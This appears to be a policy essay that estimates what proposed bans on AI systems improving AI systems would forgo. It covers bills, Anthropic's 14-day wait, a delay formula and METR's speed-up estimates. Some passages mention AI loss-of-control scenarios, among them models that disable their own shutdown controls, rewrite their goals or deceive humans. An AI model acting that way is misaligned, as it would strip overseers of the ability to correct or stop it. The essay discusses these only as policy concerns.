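# What a ban on AI systems improving AI systems would give up

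## How AI systems improve AI systems, and what counts as a forgone benefit

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same with less and less human input. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it remained speculative for decades. It has become a policy question because the companies behind the most capable models now use their current models to do much of the work of building the next ones. Several lawmakers and campaign groups want to ban this, temporarily or permanently, mainly because they fear that people would lose control of the resulting systems. A ban would slow AI progress and delay whatever benefits depend on more advanced AI. Estimating what a ban would give up requires knowing which parts of AI development AI systems already carry out, and having a consistent way to count delayed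 benefits.

### The making of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on data and adjusts the values slightly each time, so that the output gets closer to what the developers want. The network first learns to predict text. It later goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good score.

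Training models is only part of AI development. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in an attempt to cover everything a frontier developer does, from deciding what to work on to reporting results to colleagues. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more simply, by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, choose among them and try to explain odd results, while research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and look for bugs. AI has taken over far more of the engineering than of the science.

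Improving a model starts with thinking of a change that might help and deciding that it is worth the computing time. People still do most of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's researchers get from their coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. But in an experiment described in Anthropic's post *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), agents running on the company's model Claude proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other. They were working on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their results were measured by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about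 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Whether AI systems can choose well is less clear. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest the next step based on the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the April 2026 model's suggestion to the researcher's step 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of the previous November. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time on 127 other moments, where the researcher's own move had been strong. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes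 a harsher test, in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished conference papers and human researchers graded their attempts. The agents could build the infrastructure for an experiment, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

People now mostly direct and review the work of turning ideas into code. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster without breaking it. In May 2025 its model achieved about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, since much depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Longer tasks still often require human help. At OpenAI, researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that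 would take a human four to eight hours. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks every proposed change, but human review has still become a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

Language models now filter training text, create practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and grade other models' output, all at large scale. Toner and colleagues mention an employee of a frontier company who used internal AI tools to produce around a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have built himself. People still set the standards that the grading model applies. Salvaggio points out that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so it improves models unevenly.

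The next step is the training run, which occupies a large cluster of chips and often goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. OpenAI's use of agents to monitor runs also grew notably between January and August 2026. In testing, AI systems run the tests and grade many of the answers, while people design the important tests and interpret the scores. OpenAI's staff still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

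Public evidence is thinnest on chips and data centres. According to Anthropic's documentation for two of its 2026 models, quoted in Willison (2026), the company has limited how much Claude helps outsiders with frontier AI development, including AI chip design. This suggests that the help has some value, but doesn't show how much. Chip factories and power lines still take years to build.

None of these steps achieves much without the others. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this dependence with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. If AI help doubles what each researcher gets done and the supply of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. The *uplift* is how many times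 more a researcher gets done with AI help than without it, which is 2 in this example. The *pace of progress* is how fast AI capabilities rise, as a multiple of the rate in a stated earlier period, and it increases by a factor of only 1.5. A ban removes uplift, but the benefit forgone depends on the change in the pace of progress, so confusing the two overstates the loss.

### Where assistance ends and self-improvement begins

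Companies disagree about what recursive self-improvement (RSI) means. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, some apply the term to any AI contribution to improving a model, and others only to AI that improves a model fully autonomously. RSI in the looser sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that engineers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next.

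The strict sense is the useful one for weighing a ban, and Epoch AI's scale helps define it. The scale rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person leads and AI assists. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4, it leads while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective. Anthropic used nearly the same wording in September 2026 when it reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). RSI in the strict sense would require a 5 on every essential task, and the new model would have to be able to repeat the whole process.

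The step from 4 to 5 matters more than it sounds because of Amdahl's law. If people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the other nine tenths instantly, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast, however good the next model is. If AI takes over the last tenth too, that limit disappears. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on the supply of computing and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. Both the largest hopes and the largest fears about RSI depend on this. Some mathematicians and computer scientists doubt that the present trend leads there. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University said that a rising share of AI-written code suggests a helpful tool and no "great leap".

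The benefits a ban would forgo depend on where lawmakers draw the line. No company had announced a closed loop by September 2026, so a ban on only the closed loop would forgo acceleration that has not happened yet. A broader ban could cover all *AI-run AI research*, meaning any work on building or improving AI systems that an AI system does itself, from writing code to planning and running experiments. Developers would then lose tools they use every day, and progress would drop below its present pace. A line between these two would be awkward to draw. Toner and colleagues do not cleanly separate AI that helps a researcher from AI that replaces one, because real projects mix both.

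### A comparison of two futures

A forgone benefit is something good that would have happened, or happened sooner, without the ban. Counting it requires comparing two futures that start on the same day, one with the ban and one without it (the *counterfactual*).

Comparing the world after a ban with the world before it can be badly misleading, because researchers would turn to whatever work remained allowed, and only what they still could not achieve counts as a loss. A similar shift followed OpenAI's decision on August 7, 2026 to restrict work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing that its reinforcement learning work devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%. Because those other models used far more computing to begin with, the rise made up for about 85% of the drop. This was one week at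 one company, and using more computing does not prove that research progressed.

A ban would also leave many of AI's benefits in place. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if model capabilities froze at today's level, because the wider economy is still early in adopting existing models. In the first weeks of one security project, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. A later ban on AI-run AI research would not undo that. A critic who treats everything AI might do for humanity as forgone under a ban therefore overstates the loss by including benefits like these.

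Most of the remaining forgone benefit comes from delay. Human researchers would go on improving AI, so a discovery due in 2032 might come in 2034. If the discovery is worth $3 billion a year, the two-year delay costs $6 billion, which is much less than the discovery's total value. Some people would still lose the benefit entirely, such as a patient who dies in 2033 waiting for a drug that arrives in 2034. There may also be benefits that human researchers would never achieve without AI doing the research, but they are hard to name in advance.

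All of this concerns *gross loss*, the benefits a ban would give up. *Net loss* is those benefits minus the harms the ban prevents. If it is negative, the ban is worth having. Delayed harms should be counted the same way as delayed benefits. If a ban only postpones a danger by two years, its supporters can claim two years of safety, plus whatever use people make of the extra time.

### The delay formula

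A short formula turns a slower pace into years of waiting:

delay = s × T × (a/b − 1)

T is the number of years until a benefit is due at the present pace of AI progress, a is that pace, and b is the lower pace under the ban. The variable s, between 0 and 1, is the share of the wait that depends on AI progress.

Suppose a new kind of battery for power grids is due in ten years. For three of those years, engineers are waiting for an AI model good enough to design the material. The other seven years go to building factories, which better AI would not speed up. So T = 10 and s = 0.3. Suppose also that AI progress runs at 1.5 times its rate in some earlier year, and that the ban would return it to exactly that earlier rate, so a = 1.5 and b = 1. The ban would then delay the battery by 0.3 × 10 × (1.5 − 1) = 1.5 years, because three years at a rate of 1.5 produce 4.5 units of progress, which would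 take 4.5 years at a rate of 1.

Leaving out s would have given a delay of five years, more than three times too long. Extra intelligence cannot shorten some waits. Anthropic concedes, for example, that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Outsiders have only begun to measure a/b. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure it directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

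The formula applies to a ban that lasts at least until the benefit arrives, so under a permanent ban the delay grows with T. With the same s, a battery due in thirty years would come 4.5 years late. After a temporary ban, however, the pace recovers, so if the ban lasts D years and ends while engineers are still waiting for the AI model, the delay is D × (1 − b/a). With the same paces, a two-year ban would delay the battery by eight months, whether it was due in ten years or thirty. This assumes that progress returns to its old pace immediately. Developers who had lost their teams and tools would take longer to recover, while those who had saved up chips and untested ideas could make up some of the lost time. A temporary ban that legislators keep renewing would have the same effect as a permanent one.

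The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a constant pace on each path. Suppose that without the ban, the pace of AI progress would have risen from 1.5 in the first year to 2.5 in the second and 3.5 in the third. The 4.5 units would then have taken a little over two years instead of three, and the true delay would be about 2.4 years rather than the formula's 1.5. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the formula understates the loss, and the error grows the longer the acceleration would have lasted. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a July note for METR (2026), discuss a new economic model of whether that feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. If progress would have leveled off without a ban, the formula instead overstates the loss. The experts whom Toner and colleagues brought together could not agree on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to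 level off.

A smaller problem with s is that it splits the wait into two consecutive parts, but in real projects the parts overlap. If the battery company can put up its factory buildings before it knows the material, some of the AI delay doesn't lengthen the wait, because the company would have spent that time on construction anyway.

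## What the proposed bans would forbid

How much a ban would slow AI depends first on what it forbids, and the proposals of autumn 2026 differ widely. The broadest would make it a crime to possess an AI system that can automate AI research, even for someone who never uses it that way. The mildest is one company's promise to wait two weeks before using a new model to develop the next one. Several of the others still exist only as summaries or public statements, and nobody can say exactly what would be lost under them until someone drafts the legal text.

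### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

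*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. Matching human performance is a low bar, since people generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond even human-level AI, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) points out. Today's best models already match people on many tasks, so a court that read "a broad range" loosely might decide that companies are selling superintelligence now.

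For AI-run AI research, the important part of the bill is a separate ban on any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen quotes the wording in the libertarian magazine Reason. A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. According to Roll Call, others include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

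The bill bans systems for having certain abilities, which is much broader than banning an activity. Suppose a model can do AI research, but a hospital uses it only to summarise patient records. The hospital could keep the model under a ban on AI-run AI research, but the precursor clause would make it and everyone else give the model up. People would then also lose the benefits of existing models, which a ban on the activity would not affect.

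Schlangen argues that the clause would outlaw what frontier labs are building today. In a September press release, the sponsors described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", and also to get around restrictions and hack into computers, another trait on the list. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI help. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but Schlangen notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

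I think a defence lawyer would have an answer to part of this.

The clause refers to automating "the process" of AI research. That could mean the whole process, which would leave out present models because people still choose most of the research questions and decide which models to scale up. A press release also isn't a statute. But this narrow reading wouldn't exempt present models if they can also hack into computers, since one trait is enough. Schlangen also complains that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because the prohibition depends on the listed traits, not the term.

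His broader objection is that the bill targets systems for what they could do, even if they have done no harm. The sponsors would probably accept that description. They compare their penalties, up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which apply whether or not a weapon is ever used.

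The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a team that suspects its next model might show a forbidden trait would risk prison by going ahead. Cautious teams would therefore decide not to build some models that would have been legal. The rules on possession and funding would lead to the same caution among those who don't build models, such as investors, or universities that keep copies of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run).

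Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill for other reasons. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he rejects a permanent, unilateral ban. He was writing on September 3, when the sponsors had announced the bill but not yet unveiled it. Their announcement that day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, included a plan to seek international agreements, which partly addresses his objection to acting alone. But the American ban would not wait for those agreements, and the ban on superintelligence is still permanent.

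### Narrower bans on self-improvement

The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027. In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X, and in a podcast interview released on November 11 he called for a "skinny bill" on the subject, which he thought might attract some Republicans. It would apply "until we have better control on the situation", so he seems to want a temporary ban.

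Reason reports that when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the Sanders–Casar bill. If the drafters copy the first precursor trait into the new bill, it will be shorter but will still ban systems for what they can do, and the hospital will still lose its model.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act looks more like a ban on an activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it from CNBC's report on a summary that Khanna had shared. The act would prohibit models that "recursively self-improve", as well as models that rewrite their own basic goals or disable their containment and shutdown controls without a human deciding it. Developers would have to wait for federal safeguards and for a new agency to approve the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent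 auditors would work inside every frontier lab. Employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards or *knowingly* deployed an unauthorised system. A developer who misjudges what a model can do is less likely to be penalised under that standard than under one based on recklessness.

Most of what Khanna's bill would give up depends on how "recursively self-improve" is interpreted. The bill would ban much of what frontier labs do every day if the phrase is read loosely, but only a fully closed loop if it is read strictly.

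On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards, and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Several leading labs are headquartered in California, so even a state moratorium could affect frontier AI development.

The international calls are vaguer. In September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged countries to press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, repeated the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. "Limit" could mean anything from a cap on computing to a complete stop, and countries could press companies without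 passing a law. Brakel doesn't say who would decide that the research was finished.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to limit the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing it, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because he expects great benefits from AI. He regards recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum, in a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. At one end are routine jobs that AI companies have given to models for years, such as making calculations on chips more efficient and writing code to filter data. At the other end is "full RSI", in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this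 yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which the law would bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to enhance future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones.

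Companies can keep using older models during the wait, so they lose only the difference between the new model's help and the old one's. If AI progress runs at a pace of 1.5 with the new model and 1.4 with the old one, the formula for temporary bans implies that a 14-day wait delays progress by 14 × (1 − 1.4/1.5) days, or about one day per model. A 90-day wait would delay it by six days per model. If a company finished a better model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep its research permanently one model behind, but the company would still have substantial AI help.

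Critics think a restriction that delays AI so little would achieve very little. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and calculates that a 14-day wait for each would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait, so 84 days is the most that the waits could delay AI's benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

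Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. This doesn't restrict self-improvement as such, but it probably gives up more than the 14-day wait does, because it delays everything the new model might do, including work in medicine and science.

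### Five practices under four proposals

Casar's skinny bill has no wording to apply yet. The other main proposals would treat five practices at a frontier lab as follows.

| Practice | Sanders–Casar bill | Khanna's bill | Türk and Future of Life Institute | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding assistant at a lab | Caught if the underlying model has a listed trait, as the sponsors believe current models do | Spared on the strict reading of self-improvement, caught on the loose one | In doubt | New model caught for 14 days when the work is capabilities research; older models spared |
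| AI-written training data | Caught if a frontier model writes it; in doubt for small models | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt for the new model; older models spared |
| Automated search for faster chip code | Caught if a frontier model runs it; in doubt for a single-purpose program | Probably spared | In doubt | In doubt for the new model; older models spared |
| AI-run safety testing | Caught if a frontier model runs it | Probably spared | Probably spared | Spared |
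| A system that trains its successor unaided | Caught | Caught until the agency approves it | Caught, though "limit" may not mean a full stop | Caught for 14 days |

The Sanders–Casar answers hardly change from row to row, because whether a model has a forbidden trait doesn't depend on the task. The answers are uncertain only for less capable tools. For example, a program that only tries out variations of chip code can't automate AI research, but if it made every experiment much cheaper, a prosecutor could argue that it greatly accelerates the process.

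It is unclear whether Khanna's proposal would forbid using AI to write training data. A model that writes practice problems for its successor is helping to improve AI, but people usually choose the kind of problem, set the grading standard and start the training run. In Stan's description, the phrase "on their own" follows the part about models changing their objectives and controls. If the phrase also applies to self-improvement in the final text, data that a model writes under human direction would probably be allowed.

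Anthropic's promise covers "research", so a company could argue that generating training data in bulk is production, not research. Amodei's proposed law would be harder to avoid because it would bar any use of the model to enhance future models, whether or not the work is called research. Chip code is a borderline case because its immediate purpose is to save money, but faster code also lets the same chips train a more capable model. Since the promise's 14 days begin after training, it doesn't clearly cover early versions of a model that the company might use during training.

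The Sanders–Casar approach would take frontier models away even from labs that use them for safety testing, which would hinder safety research somewhat. Yet the sponsors evidently expect someone to keep examining frontier systems, since they want the new department to monitor them and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Under Khanna's bill, safety testing would if anything increase, because the agency would set standards for it and audit the results.

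### Duration and exemptions

Bans of the same length can cause very different delays. In the earlier battery example, a two-year ban on AI-run AI research delayed the battery by only eight months because human researchers kept working. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop advanced development by people as well as by AI systems. If that halts progress entirely, a two-year pause would delay the battery by the full two years.

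Most of the proposed bans have no fixed end date and would last until a condition is met. The Sanders–Casar pause ends when the department is running and has set up its rules and reviews, and Khanna's ban ends when safeguards exist and the agency approves. A new agency might manage that in a year, or it might take five if Congress is slow to fund it or companies challenge its rules in court. The Türk and Future of Life Institute version could last longest, because it depends on a research result whose timing may be unpredictable. An expiry date would limit what a ban gives up, unless legislators kept renewing it.

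The precursor ban seems to be permanent. Schlangen describes it as separate from the temporary pause, so a model that can automate AI research would stay illegal even after the department had written its rules. That fits badly with the plan to let the department approve advanced systems. The sponsors say current models already have some of the listed traits, and it is hard to see how developers would build a more advanced general model with none of them.

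Exemptions could prevent much of the loss. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible "medical breakthroughs". Specialised AI, built for one kind of task such as predicting protein structures, would probably lack the first precursor trait because it can't do AI research. A general model that helps chemists design drugs would have the trait, even if they used it only for that. Exempting such uses would require a different kind of law, one that regulates what people do with a model.

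Khanna's approval process could grant exemptions one at a time. If the agency approved routine work on chip code within a month, most of that benefit would remain, but waiting a year for approval would have the same effect as banning the work for that year. Stan also reports that the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If the ban had the same focus, universities and smaller companies could continue the work, and some researchers would presumably move to them.

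An exemption for safety research is the hardest to write. Anthropic's wait includes one, because the wait covers only work aimed at capabilities. But the same agent can do both kinds of work, and a method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning may also make the model better at reasoning. A company that wanted to continue its capabilities research could describe much of it as safety research. Catching this would take people who can read the experiments as they happen, such as the auditors Khanna wants inside every frontier lab.

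## How much slower AI progress would become

How much a ban would delay AI progress depends on the pace of progress without the ban divided by the pace with it. Nobody has tried a ban, so the pace with one has to be estimated by measuring how much progress has sped up and subtracting the part that AI itself caused. METR made the most thorough attempt in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The assessment covers only one company and much of its evidence is secret, but most later arguments about the pace of AI research start from it.

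### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an online news report, they used about fifteen interviews with staff and internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the team saw scores for unreleased models but never tried those models itself.

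The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded tasks, into a single score. A single benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models once they all solve nearly every task in it. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

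The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. The figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

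Overall, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily grade the result, and it's uncertain how far it carries over to open-ended work. Anthropic's models are also nearing the top scores on its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in METR's later tests of public models.

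A ban would remove only the part of the speed-up that AI causes. METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80%. It confidently ruled out one other explanation, faster growth in the computing used for training, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

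Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are most of what anyone estimating b would want to see. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

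Anthropic's own public estimate had been slightly lower, with its August 2026 risk report describing a large gain in research speed that fell short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained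 rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic announced in its amended securities filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

So the company and its evaluator land close together. That is only mildly reassuring, because both worked from the same internal data.

### From a speed-up to a delay

METR's central estimate puts the pace at 1.9 times that of the earlier period, an increase of 0.9. If 80% of the increase is due to AI, a ban on all AI-run AI research would remove 0.72 of that 0.9, leaving a pace of 1.18. Progress that would have taken a year would then take 12 × 1.9/1.18 months, or about 19. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives the current trend as 29 index points a year, which the ban would cut to about 18. Using these paces in the earlier delay formula,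 the grid battery would arrive about 1.8 years late.

The same calculation for METR's other figures gives a wide range. The last column lowers AI's share to 50%, because some analysts think 80% is too high.

| Pace without a ban | Pace under a ban (AI's share 80%) | Time for a year's progress (80%) | Time for a year's progress (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.02 | 13 months | 13 months |
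| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.08 | 16 months | 14 months |
| 1.9 (central) | 1.18 | 19 months | 16 months |
| 2.9 (highest) | 1.38 | 25 months | 18 months |

There is a case for using the 1.4 row, because a ban would bind every developer and the public benefits from the best model, whoever makes it. But METR's 80% guess was about Anthropic, and nobody has published an equivalent for the rest of the industry.

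All these values assume a ban that ends all AI help but lets human researchers continue. If the ban covered only the closed loop, b would equal today's pace. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, b would be close to zero for frontier models.

The arithmetic also assumes that the causes of the speed-up add together, but they may multiply. In that case, splitting 1.9 in the same 80:20 proportion (on a logarithmic scale) gives a factor of about 1.67 for AI and 1.14 for everything else, and a year's progress takes 20 months under a ban. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) get almost the same result in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where they interpret METR's numbers as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Multiplying instead of adding makes more difference at the top of the range, where it raises the estimate from 25 months to 28.

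Another assumption is that AI contributed little before October 2025, which looks right for most of the earlier period. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. In a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used AI. By the autumn, though, AI was probably helping. If it supplied even a tenth of the earlier pace, a ban would leave 1.08 instead of 1.18, and a year's progress would take 21 months.

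The 80% is the weakest number. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of comments that the pseudonymous writer opened that year, responded to METR's assessment by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI likewise dates a 90% acceleration of the whole frontier to April 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning a year late. If AI's true share were only 20%, a ban would stretch a year's progress to just over 13 months.

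The timing partly supports this objection. AI's help grew quickly during 2026, yet the index seems to have followed a fairly straight line since the break, which looks more like the effect of one change of method than of a growing cause. For METR's account to hold, the other causes must have faded as AI's contribution rose. Cotra gives a reason to expect this. Labs find the easiest improvements first, so a lab that moves twice as fast also runs out of easy ideas twice as fast, and needs more and more help to maintain its speed.

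dprkay suggests a compromise in which scores jumped once when Anthropic built Mythos, its larger family of models, and have since risen 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's data rule out a jump alone, but this combination fits them quite well if one leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized models. A ban that starts now can't take back a jump that has already happened. With a pace of 1.63 and AI's share at 80%, a year's progress would take about 17 months.

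### Why output per researcher overstates progress

People in the debate also cite numbers much larger than 1.9. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as they had in 2021–2024. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model raised their output fourfold. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Using any of these figures as *a* would be a mistake, because they measure uplift or something even less closely related to progress.

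Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the uplift from writing eight times as much code. His post gives his own view, and he notes that others at METR disagree. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest economic model of a job with two parts, research output is then the square root of code output times the square root of everything else, so eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

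Kwa shows that this estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If AI made each hour of coding 23 times as productive, researchers must have cut coding to 17% of their time and used the rest for other work, since total code rose only eightfold. Their uplift then comes to 2.75. If AI made each hour of coding only 4.2 times as productive, they must now spend 95% of their time coding, and the uplift comes to 3.07. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and Kwa settles on about 2.5.

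The code figures are more open to challenge than the model, because AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, tasks on which developers could use AI had roughly 1.8 times as many lines, although the data were thin. If that held at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold and uplift would be close to 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to eight times the old level by mid-2026.

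People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies in a project and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. They may write some of this code because working with agents is fun. A commenter on Kwa's post described a related problem, that a team can test more product ideas than before and still find good ones about as often. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. However, Kwa's calculation leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, his estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

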